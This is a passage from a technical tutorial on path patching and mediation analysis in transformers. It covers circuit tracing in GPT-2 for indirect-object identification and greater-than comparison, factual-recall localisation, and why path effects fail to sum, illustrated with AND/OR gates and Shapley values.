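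**Previous-token heads.** At the second "John" (S2), an induction head has to find the token that followed the first "John". It can do so if an earlier head has recorded at "went" (S1+1) that the preceding token was "John", because the key at "went" then matches the query at S2. Wang and colleagues therefore took the induction heads' keys at S1+1 as receivers and found two main senders, heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mostly to the previous token. When they took the induction heads' queries at S2 as receivers instead, they found no significant sender.

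"Interpretability in the Wild" tests whether these roles hold outside the IOI templates by running the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other head did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after the current token's first occurrence, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to the first occurrence itself.

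### One sender, different effects

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the correct answer through the S-inhibition heads' values and work against it through the same heads' keys. The values at S2 supply the position of S1, while the keys at S2 help determine how much attention S2 receives from END. The opposite effect through the keys would make sense if the normal output of 0.1 and 3.0 made S2 a weaker match for the S-inhibition heads' queries, but Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

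Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 show up only in the sweep over the keys, and their attention patterns are less clear-cut. From S2, head 0.10 attends to S1 but also to tokens in between, and 5.8 gives S1+1 a weight of less than 0.1. Wang and colleagues called them fuzzy duplicate-token and induction heads, and suggested that they amplify the position signal from the other heads. Patching only the values would have missed these three heads and made 0.1 and 3.0 look simply helpful. Patching keys and values together could have let the two effects of 0.1 and 3.0 partly cancel. A sender's importance for the task therefore depends on which receiver is chosen.

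The choice of receiving head can matter as much as the choice of input. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues patched into the queries of five mover heads and found that the main senders were three inhibition heads. Using different subsets of the mover heads as receivers made no noticeable difference. But when they patched into the queries of the negative mover 19.1, the main senders were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, a mostly different set.

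Wang and colleagues did not trace the inputs of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Copy Suppression* that the name movers control where these heads attend in the IOI task. The name movers are the senders in this connection, so a trace that uses them only as receivers will not find it.

The senders that path patching finds also depend on the task. Merullo and colleagues asked GPT-2 medium for the colour of one of three objects described in the prompt. Many of the same mover heads produced the answer, but the main senders into their queries were heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which collect information from the question. Patching the inhibition heads into those queries raised the logit difference by about 1–3%, so these heads were slightly harmful on this task.

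### Several receivers at once

In most of these experiments, the receiver was a set of inputs. For a sender $h$ and receivers $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the third forward pass gives each receiver the value

$$\tilde r_i = r_i\big(h(x_c),\; H_{-h}(x_r)\big),$$

where $H_{-h}$ again stands for the outputs of all the other heads. The fourth pass runs the reference prompt with every $\tilde r_i$ in place, and the effect is

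$$E\big[\,Y(x_r \mid do(r_1 = \tilde r_1, \dots, r_k = \tilde r_k)) - Y(x_r)\,\big].$$

Each receiver therefore gets the sender's influence as if no other head had changed, even when one receiver comes before another in the network. In the fourth pass, the earlier receiver changes its head's output, but the saved value at the later receiver overrides any effect of that change there. The main routes from the sender, 7.9, to the receivers, the queries of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are as follows.

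| Route | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 → query of 9.9 | open | a selected route |
| 7.9 → query of 10.0 | open | a selected route |
| 7.9 → 8.10 → query of 9.9 | blocked | 8.10 stays frozen while the receiver's value is computed |
| 7.9 → 9.9 → query of 10.0 | blocked | the saved query of 10.0 overrides the change |
| 7.9 → query of 9.9 → 9.9's output → 10.7 → logits | open | heads after the receiver recompute |
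| 7.9 → logits, without passing a receiver | blocked | 7.9 has its reference output in the fourth pass |

The block between 9.9 and 10.0 applies only to 10.0's query. The keys and values of 10.0 are not receivers, so they are recomputed, and a change in 9.9's output can still reach them at END.

A small linear model shows how much these cuts can matter. Suppose the sender outputs $s$, and two later heads output $A = s$ and $B = s + A$. The score is $Y = A + B$, and $s$ is 0 on the reference prompt and 1 on the counterfactual.

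- With only $A$'s input as the receiver, $A$ becomes 1. $B$ recomputes from the reference $s$ and the new $A$, giving 0 + 1 = 1. The score rises by 2.
- With only $B$'s input as the receiver, $A$ stays at 0 and $B$ becomes 1. The score rises by 1.
- With both inputs as receivers, $A$ becomes 1. $B$ keeps its saved input of 1, which was computed while $A$ was still 0. The score rises by 2.

Adding $B$ to a set that already contains $A$ leaves the result at 2, because it opens the route from $s$ to $B$ but closes the one from $s$ through $A$ to $B$. With all the routes open, the score would rise by 3. So even in a linear model, the effect of a set of receivers is not the sum of its members' individual effects.

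Wang and colleagues used activation patching to test what the S-inhibition heads write, because some later name movers and negative heads depend on earlier heads of the same kind. Path patching would have ignored those connections.

The experiment doesn't restrict the routes an effect can take after the receivers. A change in 9.9's query alters 9.9's output, which can reach the logits directly or through any later MLPs and heads. The earlier the receiver, the more routes the measurement includes. When Wang and colleagues patched 4.11 into the keys of the induction heads, they measured its effect along every route from those heads to the output. The result fits their account, in which the signal continues through the S-inhibition heads and then the name movers, but it doesn't show that the signal took this route. Testing that would require selecting the whole path from input to output.

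### Backward tracing as a search procedure

Each step takes its receivers from the step before, so if one step misses a head, later sweeps will also miss any head that affects the output only through it. For example, the eight backup name movers had little direct effect at first, and Wang and colleagues identified them only after disabling the three main name movers. By then they had traced the circuit back from the inputs of the main name movers, so they had not tested which earlier heads feed the backups.

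Still, tracing can find heads that a simpler search misses. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the output of each head in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted prompts by swapping names and measured effects by the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that recovering the full circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

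A researcher who traces by hand decides at each step which effects are large enough to follow. An alternative is to fix the number of heads kept at each step. Oh and Demberg (2026) did this in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, using a task in which a prompt lists the contents of several boxes, swaps two of them and asks what one box now contains. They worked backwards in five steps, alternating between query and value receivers, and kept the top 50, 50, 25, 10 and 10 heads. In Gemma 2 9B, they then removed the heads that contributed less than 1% to accuracy, which left 38 of the model's 672 heads. This circuit reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

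None of the ten heads from the last step remained after the removal. Oh and Demberg suggest that the residual stream may already contain the information these heads supply. A fixed quota also selects ten heads whether or not ten matter. This reduces the risk of missing a relevant head but can pass irrelevant ones on as receivers.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automated the decision with thresholds, building on Zhang and Nanda's rule. Their program starts with the logits as the receiver and measures the effect of every head. Heads that pass the thresholds join a queue, and the program takes each one in turn as the next receiver until the queue is empty. A sender with effect $x$ passes if

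$$|x| - |\bar X| > K' \cdot \text{SD}(X), \qquad K' = K + \frac{2}{\sqrt{l_s H}},$$

where $X$ is the set of effects on the current receiver, $l_s$ is the sender's layer and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. The extra term makes the test stricter for early layers. In GPT-2 small it adds 0.58 in the first layer and 0.17 in the twelfth. A second threshold, $\epsilon$, discards all senders for a receiver if none of them has an effect above $\epsilon$.

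The results depend heavily on these settings. Andersen and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $K$ and $\epsilon$ on IOI in GPT-2 small and got circuits of between 13 and 115 heads. They measured performance by giving every head outside the circuit its corrupted activation and calculating how much of the original logit difference remained. With $\epsilon$ at 0.02, raising $K$ from 1 to 1.5 reduced the circuit from 23 heads to 19 and its performance from 94% to 53%. They chose an automatic circuit of 21 heads that reached 97%. The circuit they had traced manually had 15 heads, 14 of them also in the automatic circuit, and reached 76%.

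Their description identifies a receiver only by its layer and head number, without separating queries, keys and values. If the program patches all three inputs together, it cannot detect opposite effects like those of heads 0.1 and 3.0, and a head whose effects cancel may fall below the threshold.

Each new receiver requires another sweep, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Andersen and colleagues therefore propose Accelerated Path Patching, which removes unpromising heads before the search. It scores heads in two ways, both without patching. One score combines a head's weights with the size of its activations on clean prompts. The other replaces those activations with the difference between clean and corrupted ones, which gives higher scores to heads that respond to the task. The method keeps every head that either score selects and runs the automatic search on those heads only.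 On average this removed 56% of the heads, and the whole procedure was 60–93% faster than the search on the full model.

Andersen and colleagues tested it on five tasks in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The circuits reached an average performance of 70%, compared with 76% for the full search. The IOI results show how the accuracy varied:

| Model | Full search: heads, performance | Accelerated: heads, performance | Share of the full search's heads recovered |
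|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21, 97% | 19, 82% | 86% |
| GPT-2 large | 193, 93% | 92, 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62, 76% | 36, 76% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 121, 61% | 137, 62% | 74% |

The last column measures agreement with automatic path patching, which can miss heads or include unnecessary ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the faster search found a circuit with 26 fewer heads and the same performance, so a low share does not necessarily mean a worse circuit. In GPT-2 large, however, performance fell by 24 percentage points.

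Removing heads first also adds another stage at which the search can miss heads. In GPT-2 small, filtering by score left 54 heads for the IOI task, including 19 of the 21 that the full search had found. The other two could not appear in the accelerated circuit at any threshold, and the accelerated search could not use them as receivers to find the heads that feed them.

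## MLP layers inside or outside the path

In the IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs, so an edge between two heads includes every route through the MLPs in between. This suits a study of attention heads, but the effect attributed to the sender includes whatever the MLPs do to its signal, and no MLP can appear as a component of the circuit.

The IOI task does depend on MLPs. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with their averages over p_ABC prompts. Removing any single MLP after the first in this way made little difference, but removing all eleven together took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Removing only the first, MLP 0, also reversed the sign, but Zhang and Nanda point out that MLP 0 strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task, so we learn little about IOI in particular from removing it. These knockouts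 also don't show what the MLPs compute.

### MLPs as nodes: the greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, treated each MLP as a node of its own. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. If $YY$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of the ending $y$, their outcome measure is the probability difference,

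$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y.$$

The probability difference ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. The counterfactual prompt has a start year ending in 01. On that prompt, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 will instead raise the probability of years after 1701, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

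Hanna and colleagues used all 144 heads and all 12 MLPs as senders. They first patched only the edge from each sender to the logits, at the last token, and kept every other component at its reference value. MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 had the largest effects, along with head 9.1. But an MLP works at a single position, and the start year is several tokens earlier, so some head must move that information to the last token.

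To find the heads, they worked backwards through the MLPs. MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11, so for each sender $C$ they patched the paths $C$ → MLP 10 → logits and $C$ → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits together. MLP 10 recomputes in this run because it lies on both paths. They found that MLP 11 relies mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 relies on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the induction heads of the IOI circuit. Many of the six also affect the logits directly, though more weakly than the MLPs do.

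With MLPs as nodes, their own effects can also be split by route:

| Sender | Drop in performance, direct edge to the logits patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has only the direct edge. Patching the whole output of MLP 8 would have shown that MLP 8 matters, but not that it acts mainly through later MLPs.

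Hanna and colleagues then projected each component's output onto the vocabulary. The heads they examined attend to the start year and raise the score of $YY$, which counts as a wrong answer. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after $YY$, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first fifty of them. The heads therefore supply the start year that the MLPs use to make the comparison.

They did not run the IOI version of the experiment, in which only heads are senders and the MLPs are recomputed. In that version, all seven heads would probably have looked like direct contributors, since their signals could reach the output through MLPs 8–11. The circuit would have contained heads that find the start year but no component that compares it with the possible end years. Recomputing the MLPs does less harm in the IOI task because the name movers already write the correct name.

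An MLP is made up of neurons, which can be patched individually. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct edge from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron can perform the greater-than comparison, because its activation only scales a fixed pattern of logits, but the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of it.

To check the whole circuit, they gave the normal prompt to the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 0.727, close to the full model's 0.817. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −0.366.

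### Overlap among the early MLPs

Hanna and colleagues also traced what feeds the heads' values at the start-year token. The main senders were MLPs 0–3 and three heads in the first layer. Each of these MLPs relied on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 did not rely on MLP 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether these MLPs form a chain. They replaced an MLP's output with its average over 01 prompts and measured the mean logit of the correct endings minus the mean logit of the wrong ones. Replacing MLP 1's output lowered this difference by 0.374 and replacing MLP 2's lowered it by 0.517, which add up to 0.891. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, and the extra 0.216 is their cross-interaction.

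In a pure chain, removing an early MLP already takes away part of the later one's input, so the joint loss should be smaller than the sum and the cross-interaction negative. Two of the six pairs don't fit:

| Pair | Cross-interaction, average patched in | Cross-interaction, value from the paired 01 prompt patched in |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
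| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

MLP 2 apparently duplicates part of the function of MLPs 1 and 3, so in each pair, one MLP matters more when the other is removed. This is compatible with the path patching results, because one MLP can feed into another and also duplicate part of its function. But scoring MLPs 1 and 2 separately would understate their joint importance by about a fifth.

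### MLPs cut out of the graph: factual recall

A researcher can also reverse the IOI convention by freezing the MLPs and letting the attention heads recompute. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) did this at one token position to find where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts. A typical prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

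"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (for example, "The Space Needle"). Over 1,000 facts, this lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The experiment then restored parts of the clean run one at a time, so it measures denoising effects. Restoring the residual state at the subject's last token in layer 15 regained 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token across ten adjacent layers regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs in the same way regained only 1.6. Ten layers had to be restored together because single layers had negligible effects.

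These figures don't show whether a restored state needs the later MLPs in order to help. To test this, Meng and colleagues modified the graph:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every MLP output at the subject's last token.
2. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert the clean residual state at that token in one chosen layer.
3. In the same run, hold the MLPs at that token to their stored outputs, so that they cannot respond to the clean state.
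4. Compare the gain in probability with the gain when the MLPs do respond.

With $P$ for the probability of the correct answer, $h$ for the restored state and $m$ for the later MLP outputs at the same token, the gain in the modified graph is

$$P\big(x_r \mid do(h = h(x_c),\; m = m(x_r))\big) - P(x_r).$$

Here the reference input $x_r$ is the corrupted prompt and the counterfactual input $x_c$ is the clean one. Meng and colleagues describe this as probing a path-specific effect along paths that avoid the MLPs. But the paths avoid the MLPs only at the subject's last token, because MLPs at later tokens are still recomputed.

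With the MLPs frozen, restoring clean states in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring them in higher layers kept most of its effect. A clean state from a higher layer already includes the output of the middle-layer MLPs, so its effect no longer depends on them. Freezing the attention modules at the same token produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that mid-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

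This is an average pattern with exceptions. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, for instance, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### Challenges to the mid-layer account

The noise may exaggerate the role of the middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject, depending on how many layers they restored together. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that no real text produces, though they don't call the original results illusory. Meng and colleagues had found similar patterns with other noise distributions, but those checks did not include swapping real subjects.

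Restoring several layers together also sharpens the peak. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that, with a window of three, the value plotted at layer 10 is the effect of restoring layers 9, 10 and 11 together. Zhang and Nanda found that such windows give a more pronounced peak than restoring each layer separately and summing the effects. Both criticisms concern the restoration results, and neither is based on repeating the test with frozen MLPs.

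The freezing test has given less consistent results for attention. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated it on the 28-layer GPT-J. Restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers had a strong effect, but the freezing results suggested that attention was not an important mediator. Freezing the MLPs again greatly reduced the effect. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same disagreement in Qwen 2.5 and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Restoring early attention outputs had a strong effect, but freezing those attention modules barely reduced the effect being tested. GPT and LLaMA models followed the original MLP pattern.

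Choe and colleagues concluded that the freezing test fails to suppress attention's influence. They instead zeroed the attention or MLP updates at the subject's last token over five consecutive layers, and found that early attention contributed more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based models.

The disagreement may come from the design of the freezing test. A subject usually spans several tokens, and the restoration test inserts an attention output from the clean run, where all of them were intact. In the freezing test, only the state at the last token is clean. The attention modules there still read the noisy tokens before it, so their output carries little clean information for freezing to remove. An MLP reads only its own position, so it can respond fully to the restored state. If this is right, the small gap for attention is weak evidence that attention is unimportant, but the large gap for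 the MLPs still shows that the restored state acts through them.

### Normalisation and what to report

Layer normalisation raises the same choice as the MLPs, because a patch can change its divisor, the standard deviation $\sigma$. If a patch changes the final state from $z$ to $z + \delta$, and $w$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit difference, the patched score is

$$\frac{(z+\delta)\cdot w}{\sigma(z)} \;\text{ with the scale frozen,} \qquad \frac{(z+\delta)\cdot w}{\sigma(z+\delta)} \;\text{ with the scale recomputed.}$$

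Suppose the sender contributes 6 to $z \cdot w$, the other components contribute 4, and $\sigma$ is 2, so the score is (6 + 4) / 2 = 5. Patching lowers the sender's contribution to 2 and $\sigma$ to 1.5. If $\sigma$ is frozen at 2, the score falls to 6 / 2 = 3. If $\sigma$ is recomputed, the score falls only to 6 / 1.5 = 4, because the smaller divisor enlarges every other component's contribution.

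Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the normalisation scale change with the patch, as Wang and colleagues do, because their proofs treat each block's normalisation as part of the block. If the scale is frozen instead, the effects of separate direct edges on the logits add up exactly. The same choice arises in newer models such as Llama 2. Ferrando and colleagues note that these models don't subtract the mean but still divide by a measure of the stream's size.

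In the greater-than task, including normalisation made little practical difference. Hanna and colleagues compared projections onto the vocabulary, which ignore normalisation, with direct path effects, which include it. For the most important neurons of MLP 10, the two methods gave the same patterns across years and differed only in magnitude. Changing the convention may therefore alter the reported effect sizes without changing the ranking of components.

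A reader needs every setting in the table below to reproduce a path effect. The factual-recall column describes the test with frozen MLPs.

| Setting | IOI, head to logits | Greater-than, component to logits | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input | clean prompt | clean prompt | prompt with noise on the subject |
| Counterfactual input | three unrelated names | start year ending in 01 | clean prompt |
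| Sender | one head at the last token | one head or MLP at the last token | residual state at the subject's last token |
| Other heads | frozen | frozen | recomputed |
| Other MLPs | recomputed | frozen | frozen at the subject's last token, recomputed elsewhere |
| Final normalisation scale | recomputed | recomputed | recomputed |
| Outcome | logit difference | probability difference | probability of the correct answer |

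If the researcher patches several layers together, the paper must also give the size of the window. If the corruption is random noise, the paper must give the noise's distribution and strength. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings, and found that with much weaker noise the total effect was too small to trace.

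## Why path effects need not add up

Even with all of these settings fixed, the effects of separate paths may not sum to the total effect, because a path's effect can depend on what the other paths carry. For the same reason, a path's effect can differ between noising and denoising.

### Four paths in a toy network

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, use a network with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $d = a + b - ab$. An intermediate unit $c$ supplies the product, so each input reaches $d$ both directly and through $c$. If each of the four paths has its own copy of its input, as in the procedure of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the network becomes

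$$d = a_1 + b_1 - a_2 b_2.$$

Let both inputs be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The output is then also 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 1.

To find the noising effect of $a \to c \to d$, we set $a_2$ to 0 and leave the other copies at 1. The output rises from 1 to 2, which is a loss of −1. To find the denoising effect, we set $a_2$ to 1 and the other copies to 0. The output stays at 0 because $b_2$ is 0, which makes the product 0.

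| Path | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a \to c \to d$ | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| $b \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The sum of the noising effects includes the product twice, because corrupting either input removes all of it. The sum of the denoising effects leaves it out, because restoring only one input doesn't restore the product. Only the Shapley values, which average each path's effect over different backgrounds, sum to the total effect of 1.

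### AND and OR networks

The same problem arises with only two routes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways several senders can act on one receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all the senders are active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the senders' contributions add up. The table gives the effects for two routes, $A$ and $B$, that each carry 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

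| Gate | Output | Total effect | Noising effect of each route | Denoising effect of each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $AB$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | $A + B - AB$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | $A + B$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND network, the noising effects sum to 2 and the denoising effects to 0. In the OR network, the noising effects sum to 0, because each route makes up for the loss of the other, and the denoising effects sum to 2. The ADDER network is the only one where the separate effects sum to the total for both noising and denoising.

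Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug helps this patient only when combined with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

Attention heads similarly multiply attention weights by values. Suppose a head's weight on some token is 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one, and the value at that token is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The head's output from that token is then 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Starting from the corrupted prompt, restoring only the weight leaves the output at 0, and restoring only the value raises it by 0.1. Starting from the clean prompt, corrupting only the weight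 lowers the output by 0.8, and corrupting only the value lowers it by 0.9.

These differences affect which edges a circuit search finds. Chen and colleagues prove that noising can recover all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising can recover all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates. A greedy noising search, which removes edges one at a time, still finds part of an OR gate because the last remaining edge becomes essential. A method that estimates every edge's effect from a gradient, with the rest of the network intact, misses all of the gate's edges.

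They therefore run the search in both directions. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER edges will appear in only one of them and be assigned to the wrong gate. In the language models they tested, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

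### The interaction between two routes

To derive the general result, let $Y_{ij}$ be the output when route $M$ carries input $i$ and everything else carries input $j$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The noising effect of $M$ is $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, and its denoising effect is $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$. Their difference is the interaction,

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

This formula stays the same if $M$ and the other route trade places, so both routes have the same interaction. Rearranging it gives the total effect as the sum of the two denoising effects and the interaction:

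$$Y_{11} - Y_{00} = (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + \text{INT}.$$

The total effect also equals the sum of the two noising effects minus the interaction, which is 1 in the AND network and −1 in the OR network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the decomposition for a single transformer component, where the second route is everything that bypasses the component and reaches the same point in the residual stream.

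The total effect can also be written without an interaction term, as the noising effect of one route plus the denoising effect of the other. This corresponds to the companion of the Pearl identity in the first section:

$$TE(x^* \to x) = NDE(x^* \to x) - NIE(x \to x^*).$$

If $x^*$ is the corrupted input and $x$ the clean one, the direct effect is the denoising effect of the route that bypasses the mediator. The reversed indirect effect, $Y_{01} - Y_{11}$, is the negative of the mediator's noising effect, so subtracting it is the same as adding the noising effect.

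For example, adding the product $MX$ to $Y$ in the linear model from the first section gives $M = 4X$ and $Y = 2M + 3X + MX$. As $X$ goes from 0 to 1, $Y$ goes from 0 to 15. The denoising effects are 8 for the mediator and 3 for the direct route, and the interaction is 4. The mediator's noising effect includes the interaction, so it is 8 + 4 = 12, and adding the direct route's denoising effect of 3 gives the total of 15.

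*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) gives the same kind of sum for any bundle of paths. The effect along the bundle is the change from the reference output to the output with only the bundle switched. The effect along all other paths is the change from that second output to the output with every path switched. Because the second change starts from the output where the first ends, the two effects always sum to the total effect.

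But this sum does not determine which route the interaction belongs to. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that the choice of decomposition assigns the interaction to either the direct or the indirect effect, and that this choice is often somewhat arbitrary. The three-way decomposition that Steen and Vansteelandt describe avoids the choice by listing the interaction as a separate term.

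The interaction also depends on the outcome measure. Suppose a model must choose between two names, the logit difference on the corrupted prompt is 0, and restoring each of two routes adds 2 to it. The routes do not interact on this scale. But the probability of the correct name is 0.50 with neither route restored, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The interaction in probability is therefore 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, which makes the routes look partly redundant.

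### More than two routes

With more than two routes, every group of routes can have its own cross-interaction. Let $Y(\mathcal{C})$ be the output when the routes in the set $\mathcal{C}$ carry the corrupted input and all others carry the clean one, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the clean output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the joint noising effect is

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{C}} \big[Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{M\})\big] + \sum_{\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{C},\; |\mathcal{T}| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(\mathcal{T}),$$

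$$\text{xINT}(\mathcal{T}) = \sum_{\mathcal{R} \subseteq \mathcal{T}} (-1)^{1 + |\mathcal{T} \setminus \mathcal{R}|}\, Y(\mathcal{R}).$$

For a pair, the cross-interaction is $Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$, the joint effect minus the two separate effects.

The proof is by inclusion-exclusion. The output $Y(\mathcal{R})$ appears in the sum once for every set $\mathcal{T}$ that contains $\mathcal{R}$, with a sign that alternates with the size of $\mathcal{T}$. If $k$ routes of $\mathcal{C}$ lie outside $\mathcal{R}$, the signs add up to $(1-1)^k = 0$, so the intermediate outputs cancel, leaving $Y(\emptyset)$ and $Y(\mathcal{C})$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues state the theorem for components, but the proof doesn't depend on that, so the theorem also holds for paths with separate copies of the input.

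When two routes make up the whole network, their cross-interaction is the negative of their interaction. It is −1 in the AND network, where the sum of the noising effects includes the same loss twice, and +1 in the OR network, where the sum omits the loss.

The sign of a cross-interaction does not identify the gate, because it also depends on whether the gate raises or lowers the output. In the toy network, the two paths through $c$ form an AND gate, but $c$ lowers the output. Corrupting both paths changes the output from 1 to 2, a joint effect of −1, while their separate effects sum to −2. Their cross-interaction is therefore +1, as in an OR network. The other ten cross-interactions among the four paths are zero, so this pair accounts for the whole difference between the noising sum of 0 and the total of 1.

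Testing pairs may not be enough. The table compares an AND and an OR network with three routes each.

| Three routes | Total effect | Sum of noising effects | Sum of pair cross-interactions | Three-way cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the OR network, corrupting any one or two of the three routes has no effect, but corrupting all three does. A set of $n$ routes has $2^n - n - 1$ cross-interactions, so nobody can measure all of them in a large model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairwise interactions alone.

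A sum that equals the total effect also does not prove that the routes are independent. Chen and colleagues use a small circuit that adds the output of a two-route AND gate to that of a two-route OR gate. The total effect is 2. The noising effect is 1 for each AND route and 0 for each OR route, and the denoising effects are the reverse. Both sets sum to 2 because the cross-interactions of −1 and +1 cancel.

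### Switching routes one at a time

Path effects always sum to the total effect if we switch the paths one at a time and leave each one switched. In the toy network, suppose we start from the corrupted input and restore the paths in the order $a \to d$, $a \to c \to d$, $b \to c \to d$, $b \to d$. The output goes from 0 to 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the four effects are 1, 0, −1 and 1. They sum to 1 because each step starts from the output of the step before. If we restore the two paths through $c$ in the opposite order, the −1 goes to $a \to c \to d$ instead, so the order determines which path gets the interaction. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* defines its four natural path effects by switching paths in sequence, starting with the direct path.

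Daniel and colleagues counted the possible decompositions for two mediators. Their application concerns how heavy drinking affects blood pressure through body mass index and the level of a liver enzyme. The exposure $X$ enters the nested outcome in four places, one for each path:

$$Y\big(x_1,\; M_1(x_2),\; M_2(x_3, M_1(x_4))\big).$$

A path effect is the change in the outcome when one of these four values goes from 0 to 1. The other three can each be 0 or 1, so every path effect has 2³ = 8 versions. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, but only 4! = 24 of them always equal the total effect, one for each order in which the four paths can be switched. With three mediators there would be eight paths and 8! = 40,320 orders.

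The sum that uses the reference input as background for every path, as denoising does, is not among the 24. Daniel and colleagues point out that Albert and Nelson had earlier reported each path's effect as a proportion of this sum. These proportions add up to 100% but are not shares of the total effect.

Averaging a path's effect over all the orders removes the dependence on any one of them. For each path, Daniel and colleagues give a weight of 6/24 to the version in which the other three values are all 0 and to the version in which they are all 1. The remaining six versions get 2/24 each. These are the weights of the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's gain among its members. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the paths in $S$ carry the clean input, the Shapley value of path $i$ among $n$ paths is

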